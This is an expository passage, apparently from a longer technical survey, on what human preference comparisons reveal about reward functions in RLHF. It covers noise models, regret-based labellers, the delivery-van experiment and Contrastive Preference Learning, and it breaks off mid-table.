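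The multiplier doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but it matters when an algorithm weighs reward against something with its own fixed scale. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers policies that maximise reward while staying close to a reference policy. If the penalty for moving away from the reference has a fixed weight, doubling the reward moves the policy further from it. If the algorithm limits the distance instead, the scale of the reward doesn't affect which policy it chooses.

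An unknown β causes more trouble when it varies between labellers, because the pooled labels then don't follow the Bradley–Terry model even though each labeller does. Suppose half the labels come from someone with β = 0.5 and half from someone with β = 2. For return gaps of 1 and 2, the better run gets 75% and 86% of the pooled labels. The log-odds are about 1.1 and 1.8, so the larger gap looks only 1.6 times as big as the smaller one instead of twice as big.

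### The shape of the noise

Even with one labeller and a known β, the size of a gap depends on the curve that links gaps to probabilities. Suppose people prefer run A to B 88.1% of the time, and A to C 98.2% of the time. The logistic curve turns these figures into gaps of 2 and 4, so A leads C by twice as much as it leads B. Thurstone's normal curve gives gaps of 1.18 and 2.10 in units of its own standard deviation, a ratio of 1.78. Changing the unit can't remove this disagreement, because it multiplies both gaps by the same number.

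Economists call such a model Fechnerian when the same curve converts utility differences into choice probabilities for every pair. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) identifies the normal and logistic curves as the most popular. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information in the same way.

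The choice of curve can change which action is best. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) constructs a task with three outcomes. People prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight lines, about half as steep once the reward gap exceeds 0.3, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

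Suppose one action leads to the best outcome with probability 0.61 and to the worst with probability 0.39, while the other action always leads to the middle outcome. Under the logistic curve, the gamble is worth −0.024, so the safe action is better. Under the other curve, the gamble is worth 0.005, so it is better. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the safe action better under both curves.) The difference in value is tiny, but more labels on these three pairs would never show which action is best.

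Without any assumptions about noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even which of two options is better, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose option X is worth 1 less than option Y on average, and noise shifts the difference by 2 in X's favour in 80% of choices and by 8 in Y's favour in the other 20%. This noise averages zero, yet people choose X, the worse option, 80% of the time.

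Symmetric noise rules this out, because the majority then always favours the better option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can help when symmetry is in doubt, since people usually decide faster when the gap is larger. In the example, the choices of Y come from gaps of 9 and the choices of X from gaps of 1, so the minority choices would be conspicuously fast. They prove that if the minority choices are not too much faster than the majority choices, the majority's option is at least as good, whatever the shape of the noise.

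Assumptions about noise have changed the conclusions drawn from real data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which the data favoured alternatives to expected utility when the analysts assumed equal noise in every choice. When they let the noise vary, the alternatives no longer did better on the same data.

### What additivity can restore

A learner can recover some of this information without assuming a particular curve, because return gaps are additive. Suppose people prefer A to B 88.1% of the time and B to C 88.1% of the time. If the same increasing curve applies to every pair, these two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B.

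How often A is chosen over C then tests the shape of the curve. The logistic curve predicts 98.2%, and the normal curve 99.1%. With enough labels, at least one prediction will fail. In practice, a difference of less than one percentage point could be hard to measure, particularly if a few labels are careless mistakes.

Kallus proves a general version of this argument. Suppose a learner finds a reward and a curve that together reproduce every choice probability. The true gaps must then be some increasing function m of the fitted gaps. If three items have fitted gaps of u and v between neighbours, the gap between the outer two is u + v. The true gaps add up in the same way, so

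m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds across a continuous range of gaps, its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, so the fitted gaps are the true gaps times a constant. In Kallus's setting, where people compare responses to the same prompt, this determines the reward up to one overall scale and a separate shift for each prompt.

This works only if the comparisons are varied enough. For every gap u in the range, and every small gap v, there must be three items whose gaps are u, v and u + v. Wang and colleagues' task has only three outcomes, so it provides only one such triple, and so only one equation, which both of their curves satisfy. The argument also fails if different pairs have different curves, for example because some pairs are harder to see clearly.

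Another option is to improve the policy without recovering the reward. Zhang and Ying make a small random change to a policy, ask for comparisons between runs of the old and new versions, and move the policy in the direction the majority prefers. They need to know only that the curve is increasing and symmetric. They prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, though this might not be the best policy overall.

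A majority vote over comparisons of single runs can favour the policy with the lower average return. Suppose the old policy always returns 0, and the new one returns 2 in 60% of runs and −10 in the other 40%. The new policy returns −2.8 on average, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins about 53% of the comparisons, because a run that returns −10 loses only one vote, as a slightly worse run would. Zhang and Ying therefore have the labeller compare batches of runs by their average return. As the batches grow, these averages approach 0 and −2.8, and the probability that the labeller prefers the old policy approaches about 94%. Zhang and Ying admit that people may struggle to judge the average of a large batch.

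### Comparing gambles

Comparing batches is close to comparing lotteries, which are probability distributions over runs. Theorem 3.12 covers a labeller who always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. Even without errors, these preferences reveal the sizes of the gaps between returns, whereas error-free comparisons of single runs reveal only the order of the returns.

In the courier task, ask the labeller to choose between a certain road delivery and a gamble on the shortcut, and vary the chance p that the shortcut reaches the door. The labeller is indifferent when

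8p − 2(1 − p) = 6

which gives p = 0.8. The road's return therefore lies 80% of the way from the ditch's return to that of a successful shortcut. The Bradley–Terry gaps give the same answer, since the road leads the ditch by 8 and trails the successful shortcut by 2. A labeller could also settle Wang and colleagues' example directly, by choosing between the gamble and the middle outcome.

The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that if someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, their preferences determine the utility function up to a positive multiplier and a constant shift. Here the utility is the return. Shifting every return by the same constant corresponds to potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and multiplying every return by a positive constant corresponds to multiplying the reward by that constant. The learner therefore recovers as much about the reward as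 it would from Bradley–Terry labels on whole runs with an unknown β.

With lotteries, the learner doesn't need to know which noise curve is right, but people must reason well about probabilities. Marklund and Van Roy object that a distribution over endless runs contains far too much information for a person to take in. Attitudes to risk can also distort the answers. A cautious labeller might refuse the shortcut until its chance of success reached 90%. With the successful shortcut fixed at 8 and the ditch at −2, the learner would then estimate the road's return as 7 instead of 6.

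## Comparisons without noise: only the order of returns

You can tell how far apart two returns are from how often a Bradley–Terry labeller errs. A labeller who never errs always picks the run with the higher return, however small the difference, and chooses at random only when the returns are equal. Even unlimited labels from this labeller therefore reveal only the order of the returns.

Noisy labels also reveal this order, because the better run wins more than half the time. But the order alone doesn't show how often a noisy labeller would pick the worse run. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined than Bradley–Terry comparisons do, though whether this matters depends on the task.

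### A gamble that the order can't settle

Knox and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that the order of returns is not always enough to identify the best action. In their example, an agent makes one choice and the episode ends. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either r or −10 with equal chance, where r is positive.

The only possible runs are a win, a safe run and a loss. For every positive r, the labeller prefers the win to the safe run and the safe run to the loss. But the risky action returns (r − 10)/2 on average, so it is better than the safe one only if r is above 10.

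| | r = 9 | r = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the runs, best first | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
| Average return of the risky action | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best action | safe | risky |
| Bradley–Terry labels that favour the safe run over the win | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 59,900 |

If r is really 11, a learner that estimates it as 9 will predict every error-free label correctly but still train the agent to play safe. That mistake lowers the return by only 0.5 per episode, but the same labels would also fit an r of 1,000, and playing safe would then lower the return by 495.

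Noisy labels can show whether the risky action is better than the safe one. With even odds, it is better exactly when the gap in return between the win and the safe run is larger than the gap between the safe run and the loss. A learner can tell which gap is larger by checking which pair is mislabeled less often. It doesn't need to know the curve that relates the gap to the probability of a correct label, as long as the same increasing curve applies to both pairs. If the win had a 40% chance instead, the learner would need the ratio of the two gaps, and therefore the shape of the curve.

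The learner would also need roughly 300,000 labels on each pair to tell the two mistake rates apart by two standard errors, because mistakes are very rare with leads of 11 and 10. If every reward were a tenth as large, it would need about 4,200 labels on each pair.

A labeller who follows the regret model could settle the question even without making mistakes. When r is 11, taking the risk is optimal, so the labeller ranks the win and the loss equally and puts both above the safe run. When r is 9, the safe run comes first. Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general, because the clips with the least regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions. However, the labeller must already know which action is best and, when r is 11, must prefer a run that lost 10 to one that lost nothing.

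### Tasks without chance

The order of returns is enough to find the best policy if each action's outcome is certain and the labeller compares whole runs. A policy that doesn't randomise then produces one run from each starting state, and the best policy produces the top-ranked run from each. If the courier's shortcut always reached the door, the labeller would rank that run first, and the robot should take the shortcut whether its return was 2 or 200 higher than the road's.

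With a single starting state, the order of the runs also ranks all the policies that don't randomise. Ranking policies that do randomise requires knowing the sizes of the gaps between returns. For example, a policy that produces the best run half the time and the worst run the other half might be better or worse than one that always produces a middling run. The gaps also matter when there are several starting states, because a policy's value is then an average over the runs from each.

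When clips are short, the order of their returns may not determine the best choice, even if nothing is random. In a version of Knox and colleagues' second example with concrete numbers, the agent can fail at once, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour with a reward of x per step. A labeller who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to failing whenever x is above −10. The labels are therefore the same for x = −4 and x = −6, although the detour is better than failing in the first case, with a return of −8, and worse in the second, with a return of −12.

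Two-step clips would resolve this case, because the labeller could compare the whole detour with failing and then receiving nothing. But Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clip.

### How much freedom the order leaves

If the labeller instead compares clips of every length, including the empty clip, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.10 gives two bounds on what remains unknown about the reward.

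In the best case, error-free labels reveal everything about the reward except its unit and the rewards of impossible steps. They can never reveal the unit, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the order of returns.

Comparing one-step clips with each other reveals the order of the rewards, and comparing them with the empty clip reveals which rewards are positive, negative or zero. Any other reward function that fits the labels must therefore keep the same order and signs, so at most the distances of the rewards from zero and from each other stay hidden.

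For each bound, some tasks reach it. The labels leave the most freedom in choosing the reward when no clip contains more than one nonzero reward. For example, if a robot delivers one of two parcels, worth 1 and 3, and then stops, the labels would fit values of 1 and 300 equally well.

The freedom is smallest in a task with one state and two actions, which the agent can repeat forever. The first action pays 1 and the second pays 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ × 1, exactly as much as taking the second action once. The labeller is therefore indifferent between these two clips, and any reward that fits the labels must satisfy

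R(second) = (1 + γ) R(first)

At γ = 0.9, the second action must pay 1.9 times as much as the first, and only the unit remains unknown. (One line of the published proof swaps the two actions.)

Theorem 3.11 lists changes to the reward that never affect the order of whole runs: potential shaping with equal starting potentials, multiplying by a positive number, and changing the reward of steps that no run reaches. This list is incomplete, unlike the corresponding one for noisy labels. In the courier task, rewards B and C come from other changes, which keep the order of the four runs but alter individual returns. Skalse and colleagues left the complete list as an open problem.

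### Measuring with longer clips

The one-state example relies on an exact tie, which would be a coincidence in practice. But comparisons without ties can also narrow down the ratio of two rewards, if each action can be repeated enough times. Suppose there is no discounting, action a gives a reward of 1, and action b gives a reward of 1.85, which the learner doesn't know.

| Clip of b only | Clip of a only | Labeller picks | What b must pay |
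|---|---|---|---|
| once (1.85) | once (1) | b | more than 1 |
| once (1.85) | twice (2) | a | 1 to 2 |
| twice (3.7) | 3 times (3) | b | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4 times (7.4) | 7 times (7) | b | 1.75 to 2 |
| 8 times (14.8) | 15 times (15) | a | 1.75 to 1.875 |

Each time the clip of b doubles in length, the remaining range for the ratio halves. If clips could be any length, error-free labels would therefore determine the ratio to any precision. Getting within a thousandth, however, would require the labeller to compare 1,024 repetitions of b with about 1,900 of a and notice a difference of less than one unit.

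Discounting makes this harder because later repetitions count for less. At γ = 0.9, repeating a forever gives a return of only 10, so a single b has a higher return than any number of repetitions, whether its reward is 11 or 1,000. Mixed clips can still distinguish these two values. A clip of a, then b, then a long run of a has a return of about 9.1 plus 0.9 times the reward of b. This is higher than the return of a single b if b's reward is 11, but lower if it is 1,000.

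The same method would work for Knox and colleagues' gamble if the agent could play it several times in one episode. A run with one win and one loss would return r − 10, and two safe choices would return 0, so the labeller's choice between them would show which action is better. In their example, comparisons can't show this because the episode ends after one choice, so no return combines a win and a loss. Asking the labeller to choose between lotteries, as in the previous section, would also show which action is better.

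### Assuming a simpler reward

Restricting the rewards that the learner considers can also reduce the ambiguity. In the courier task, suppose the learner assumes that every move subtracts the same amount m from the return, and that a delivery adds d whichever route the courier takes. The return is then d − 2m for the road, d − m for a successful shortcut, −m for the ditch, and 0 for standing down.

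The labeller prefers standing down to the ditch, so m is positive, and prefers the road to standing down, so d is more than 2m. Always taking the shortcut is worth d/2 − m, which is half the road's value. The road is therefore the best policy for every d and m that fit the labels, even though the labels give only the order of the four runs. Reward C, which made the shortcut best, is no longer possible because it gives a delivery by shortcut a higher value than one by road. If the customer really did value a delivery by shortcut more, the assumption would give the wrong answer.

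Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use this approach on larger tasks. A language model proposes a few measurable features, such as the share of a population that is critically ill, and the learner assumes that the return is a weighted sum of them. Each error-free label rules out some of the possible weights. The learner requests a label for the pair of runs on which the remaining weights give the most conflicting results. Finally, it uses linear programming to find weights that fit all the labels, though several sets of weights may still fit.

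In one of their tasks, controlling vehicles on a highway, a program supplied the labels. The correlation between the learned and true rankings of test runs was 0.90 after either 1,000 error-free labels or 2,000 Bradley–Terry labels. This correlation depends only on the order of the runs, so it wouldn't detect the kind of error that matters in Knox and colleagues' gamble.

### Finding the order is a sorting problem

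In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many error-free comparisons it takes to find the order of returns. They consider a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each step has its own reward for every state-action pair, so there are SA rewards to order at each step. The learner aims to find a reward that reproduces the labeller's choice on every pair of trajectories.

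If two trajectories differ only at one step, the rewards from the other steps cancel, so the labeller is in effect comparing two of the SA numbers. Ordering the numbers at that step is the same as sorting a list by comparing two items at a time.

A learner that has to choose all its questions in advance needs every possible pair in the worst case. If two items are neighbours in the final order, every other item is either above both or below both, so only a direct comparison can separate them. The learner doesn't know in advance which items will be neighbours, so it must ask about all SA(SA − 1)/2 pairs at each step, or HSA(SA − 1)/2 in total.

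A learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers can skip many of these. If the labeller prefers A to B and B to C, the learner doesn't need to ask about A and C. A list of n items has n! possible orders, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of those that remain. Sorting therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows in proportion to n log n. Over the whole episode, the number of questions is of order HSA log(SA).

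With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, for example, each step has 40 numbers to sort. Sorting them all takes at least 3,900 comparisons if these are chosen in advance. Choosing them one at a time could reduce this, but not below 800.

These are minimum figures, and sorting each step separately may not be enough, because the labeller's choices also depend on whether a gain at one step outweighs a loss at another. Drago and colleagues also assume that the learner can put together any trajectory for comparison, and acknowledge that this ignores what it takes to produce that trajectory in the environment.

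They also prove that leaving out one necessary question can make the error as large as possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and a maximum, Rmax, and the learner skips the question that would separate two neighbours. One reward that fits all the other answers puts the first neighbour close to 0 and the second close to Rmax, and another does the reverse. Theorem 4.3 therefore gives the worst-case error as Rmax. But the paper defines the error as the distance to the nearest reward that fits every answer, so the figure should be Rmax/2, because a reward that puts both neighbours near the middle also fits. In either case, answers to other questions can't make up for the missing one.

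Asking every necessary question doesn't reveal the hidden reward either. If Rmax is 10, a labeller would prefer the second of two items whether their rewards were 0.1 and 9.9 or 4.9 and 5.1. The learner can therefore predict the labeller's choices perfectly and still be wrong by almost 5 units about each item's reward.

### When mistakes are informative

Imperfect behaviour can also help a learner that watches what someone does instead of asking for comparisons. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some tasks with one state and two actions, a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a person who chooses with Bradley–Terry-style noise reveals which candidate reward is the true one.

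Suppose the first action is better than the second by 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a learner wants to work out the gap from a person's choices. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever the gap. A noisy person takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively, so a learner who sees enough choices can work out the gap.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including this noise, in small random tasks with 64 candidate rewards. With enough observations, seven of the eight could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did, provided that the learner had the right model of the person and the irrationality was of a suitable strength, since a person who acts completely at random reveals nothing. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them. A driver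 who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward gave speed enough weight. The three-step driver's behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the true reward, while the seven-step driver's gave it almost none.

These results depend on the learner knowing what kind of mistakes people make. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated other kinds of irrationality as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes random noise will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of irrationality but not its exact strength still did much better than one that assumed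 random noise. The experiments used only simulated people, so they don't show whether anyone could model a real person's mistakes this well.

A labeller's mistakes reveal the size of the gap between two returns only if they become rarer as the gap grows. Suppose a labeller reverses one answer in ten for reasons unrelated to the returns, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. The better run then wins 90% of the time whether it leads by 1 or by 100, so even a learner that understands the mistakes perfectly can't infer the gap from them. It can still work out the order, but it needs more labels than it would if the labeller made no mistakes.

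The learner also needs enough labels to measure how often people make mistakes. A single noisy label gives less information about the order of two runs than an error-free one. If the learner has no idea which run is better, an error-free label provides one bit, while a Bradley–Terry label with a return gap of 2 provides only about 0.47 bits, because it is wrong 12% of the time. Noisy labels become more useful only in large numbers, because asking a noisy labeller the same question repeatedly gradually reveals the size of the gap, whereas an error-free labeller would give the same answer every time.

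*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers to a prompt. It also points out that preference frequencies close to 100% hide large differences in importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with a mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements can look equally large.

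The first objection is weaker if the learner can pool labels from similar pairs. In the courier task, labels on many different routes could help the learner estimate the penalty for a move, even if nobody compared the same two routes twice. But the learner then relies on its assumptions about which pairs are alike, as well as its model of the noise.

Pooling doesn't remove the harm from noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a predicted scaling trend on 300,000 comparisons, first with error-free labels and then with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of them. With noisy labels, the results still followed the trend, but slightly less closely, and the theory predicts the same trend only when there are more comparisons. Taking a majority vote among several labellers would remove many of these mistakes, but it would also discard the size of the majority,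 which is the part of the data that reveals the gap between the two returns.

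## The delivery-van experiment: do people judge by summed reward?

The labellers in the last two sections compared returns, with or without mistakes. Knox and colleagues tested whether people do this. They taught people the rewards of a small driving game, showed them pairs of three-step clips and asked which clip they preferred. Because the team had set the rewards, they could work out which clip a labeller who sums rewards would prefer and compare that with what people chose. Summed reward predicted the choices better than guessing, and regret predicted them better than summed reward.

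### The game and the labellers

A delivery van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. It receives a reward of +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A cell may also hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The van can collect the same coin repeatedly, but a coin at best cancels the penalty for the move, so circling over one can't increase the total reward. The team wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

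Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, with rewards shown as dollars, and then drove twice on the map used for the experiment. Each person labelled 40 to 50 pairs and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing one. The team discarded the "can't tell" answers.

Of 143 participants, 58 did badly on a comprehension test, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. Excluding them left 50 people and 1,812 labels. Summed reward and regret both predict that people will avoid the sheep, so excluding people who preferred hitting it probably didn't favour either model. But the results come from people who understood the rewards unusually well.

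The team chose the pairs in two stages. In the first, they picked many pairs on which the two models favour different clips. Both clips in each of these pairs made the same number of moves before any ending, which caused the constant-offset failure described earlier. The team added the second stage to help the summed-reward model, using pairs in which only one clip reached an ending and pairs in which the two clips ended at different times. The first stage supplied 1,437 of the labels. (The paper gives 311 for the second, which leaves 64 unexplained.)

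### Measuring a clip by its regret

The regret model scores each action by how much it lowers the best return still available. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from acting optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of the action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages, so a clip containing only optimal actions has a regret of 0. The probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of the difference in their regrets, and the clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

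Suppose the van is on an ordinary road, five moves from the destination. The first four moves each give a reward of −1 and the last gives 50, so the best possible return is 46. One clip shows the van driving two cells towards the destination, and another shows it driving two cells away.

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the last cell | 48 | 44 |
| Best total, given the clip | 46 | 42 |
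| Regret | 0 | 4 |

A labeller who sums rewards picks each clip half the time, while one who follows regret picks the first 98% of the time.

The table calculates regret with a shortcut that works whenever actions have deterministic outcomes. The values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, so regret equals V\*(start) minus the clip's total reward and minus V\*(end). If two clips also share a starting state and both run to the end of the episode, they differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in return, and the clip with the higher return has the lower regret. The two models' predictions therefore differ only when clips stop early, start in different states or involve chance.

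In the courier task, whether the shortcut succeeds depends on luck. Taking it lowers the expected return from 6 to 3, so its regret is 3 whether the robot reaches the door or the ditch. A labeller who judges by regret would prefer the road to a successful shortcut 95% of the time, while one who compares returns would prefer the successful shortcut 88% of the time.

### What people preferred

For each model, Knox and colleagues fitted a single parameter, the scale of the rewards, to the van labels and measured the average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the answer a person gave, so neither model predicted individual answers well. The gap between the models might be smaller on pairs chosen at random, because the team had favoured pairs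 on which the models disagree.

A second test held the difference in summed reward fixed. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, measured by V\*(end) − V\*(start), both among pairs where the first clip's summed reward was lower by exactly 1 and among pairs where it was lower by exactly 2. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, whereas a labeller who only sums rewards would show no such correlation.

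The team also let the data choose how much weight to give each part of the regret formula:

| | Value of the start | Summed reward | Value of the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Best fit to the labels | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

People gave almost full weight to where the van ended up but only about half weight to where it began. They would therefore tend to prefer a well-driven clip that starts near the destination to one that starts far away, even though both have a regret of 0.

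### How many labels each model needs

A model that predicts people's preferences better could still be a poor one for learning a reward. Knox and colleagues first tested this without people, on 100 randomly generated delivery grids. They used each model to label pairs of clips, then to learn a reward from those labels. They counted the grids on which the resulting policy scored above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

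| Labels | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

These counts show how useful the labels would be if people followed each model exactly. Three labels were sometimes enough because the learner had only a few weights to fit, one for each kind of cell or event.

With about 180 human labels or more, both models always led to a score above 0.9 on the original map. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. On 100 new maps, with about 90 or about 360 labels, rewards learned with the summed-reward model fell short roughly twice as often as those learned with the regret model. At several other data sizes, the two models did about equally well. So once the data included the second-stage pairs, using the wrong model of the labeller often did little harm.

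The regret model is also harder to fit. Calculating regret requires the optimal values under the learner's current guess at the reward, and that guess changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues therefore prepared 70 policies in advance and recorded how often each was expected to enter each kind of cell. A policy's value under a new guess is then a weighted sum of these numbers, and the best of the 70 policies approximates the optimal one. This was practical for a reward with six weights, but they acknowledge that choosing suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

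### What regret labels identify

Theorem 3.1 covers any labeller who picks the clip with lower regret more than half the time and chooses at random when the regrets are equal, as well as a labeller who never errs. Given unlimited labels on every pair of clips of some fixed length, any reward that reproduces the labels has the same optimal policies as the hidden reward.

The proof uses a fact from the previous section, that clips made entirely of optimal actions have the least regret, so they tie with one another and are preferred to all other clips. These clips show which actions are optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those actions. Two rewards that produce the same labels rank the same clips highest, so they have the same optimal policies. The proof doesn't require noise or a known discount factor, and it holds for risky actions, where error-free comparisons of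 returns can fail.

But knowing the optimal policies is much less informative than knowing the reward. In the courier task, the road has a regret of 0, the shortcut 3 and standing down 6. If standing down returned −54 instead of 0, its regret would rise to 60, but a labeller who never errs would give the same answers. A robot that takes the road nine times in ten and otherwise stands down has an average return of 5.4 under the original reward and 0 under the new one, while always taking the shortcut returns 3 under both. We therefore can't tell from the labels which of these two policies is better.

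If the labels have logistic noise, the learner can infer both the order and the size of the regrets from the labels' log-odds. A policy's value is the best possible value minus its expected total regret, so the learner can then rank every policy in that environment.

Even these labels don't determine the reward, because potential shaping changes Q\* and V\* by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged. For example, moving 3 units of reward from the second road move to the first changes how a summed-reward labeller judges the lane-to-door clip, but not how a regret labeller does. So if people judge by regret, comparisons of clips of every length reveal the reward only up to shaping, whereas they reveal all of it if people sum rewards.

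The theorem also assumes that labellers recognise optimal behaviour and ignore luck, as in the earlier gamble. Knox and colleagues made the van's best route hard to find, partly to test the model where people would sometimes fail to recognise that route.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most learners assume that people judge by summed reward, whether or not they do. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues worked out what such a learner recovers if the labels follow regret. The summed-reward and regret models both add up one number per step and pass the difference between the two totals through the logistic function. The learner therefore recovers the optimal advantages, which are the numbers that explain the labels, and treats them as rewards. In the courier task, it would assign 0 to each road move, −3 to the shortcut and −6 to standing down.

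With a perfect fit, this mistake is nearly harmless. The advantages equal the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, apart from differences due to luck, so the best policies stay the best. The best action can also be identified from the next reward alone, and in simulations on 100 grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the summed-reward model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

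Errors in a real fit can make the agent circle a loop forever. But if every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going. To see how often this matters, the team compared two ways of using the same fitted numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. One treated them as rewards and planned ahead, and the other took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Including steps after the end of an episode moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, where it should be, but didn't remove the error.

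### Learning the policy without a reward

If the labels reveal advantages, the learner may not need a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train a policy directly on the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight α. In this version, the optimal policy π\* and the optimal advantage are linked by

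A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s)

An action's advantage is therefore α times the logarithm of its probability. Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(α Σ₁ ln π(a | s) − α Σ₂ ln π(a | s))

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the terms along each clip. Training adjusts π to make the observed labels as probable as possible, using the same kind of loss as before.

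Suppose a state has two actions, and 90% of labels favour the first. With α = 1, the best-fitting policy takes the first action 90% of the time, because ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 is 2.2, the log-odds of 0.9. With α = 0.5, the best-fitting policy takes it 98.8% of the time.

This method also removes the constant offset. Adding the same number to every log-probability would multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, so they would no longer sum to 1.

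Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels from a noisy regret labeller, the method finds the optimal policy. With fewer labels, they guarantee only that the policy is optimal for some reward, which may not be the hidden one. Many policies can fit a small data set equally well, including policies that favour actions that appear in no clip. In simulated robot manipulation from camera images, the method matched approaches that learn a reward first, and ran 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it did better than they did on five of six tasks.

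Later work, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on the same idea. But the optimal advantage assumes perfect behaviour after each action, and the agent in a clip may be far from perfect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 criticism that this confuses chance in the environment with the agent's own behaviour, especially when clips come from many different policies. It defines regret as the best value available in a state minus the value that the agent that produced the behaviour could expect after its action. A good first step then gets less credit if that agent usually follows it with poor ones. Language models trained with this version improved consistently on mathematical reasoning and human-preference data.

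### When the labeller is wrong about the world

Regret depends on what the labeller thinks is optimal, and the labeller may be mistaken. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot in a row of cells with a treasure to its right. One clip shows it moving one cell left, to the edge, and another shows it moving two cells right. A labeller who wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so that moving off the left edge brings the robot out beside the treasure, may prefer the first clip. A learning algorithm that correctly models the row as not wrapping around, and assumes the labeller does too, will infer a large reward on the left.

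In Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model, described earlier, the labeller adds an expected future return V to the clip's rewards. The mistaken belief therefore gives the left edge a high V. The learner can separate V from the reward because a step's reward counts wherever the step appears in a clip, while V depends only on where the clip ends. If the labeller gives no extra credit to clips that pass through the left edge and end elsewhere, the edge itself must have no reward.

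Their Alignment Theorem assumes that the person's preferences over endless futures follow some reward, and that their preferences over clips follow from some imagined continuation, which needn't be accurate. If a reward and V together reproduce the clip preferences, that reward ranks futures as the person does. This holds even when the labels have no noise, because clips can be any length and long ones can mix good and bad events in different proportions.

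Marklund and Van Roy tested the approach with two simulated labellers on a 5 × 5 grid. Both were given the same goal corner for the robot, but one judged clips as if the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the shared reward from either labeller, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips. Larger values of V slowed learning because they obscured the differences in reward. Showing pairs of clips that ended in the same state sped up learning because V then cancels.

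They also worked out which combinations of labeller and learner recover the person's goals from unlimited data:

| Labels follow | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
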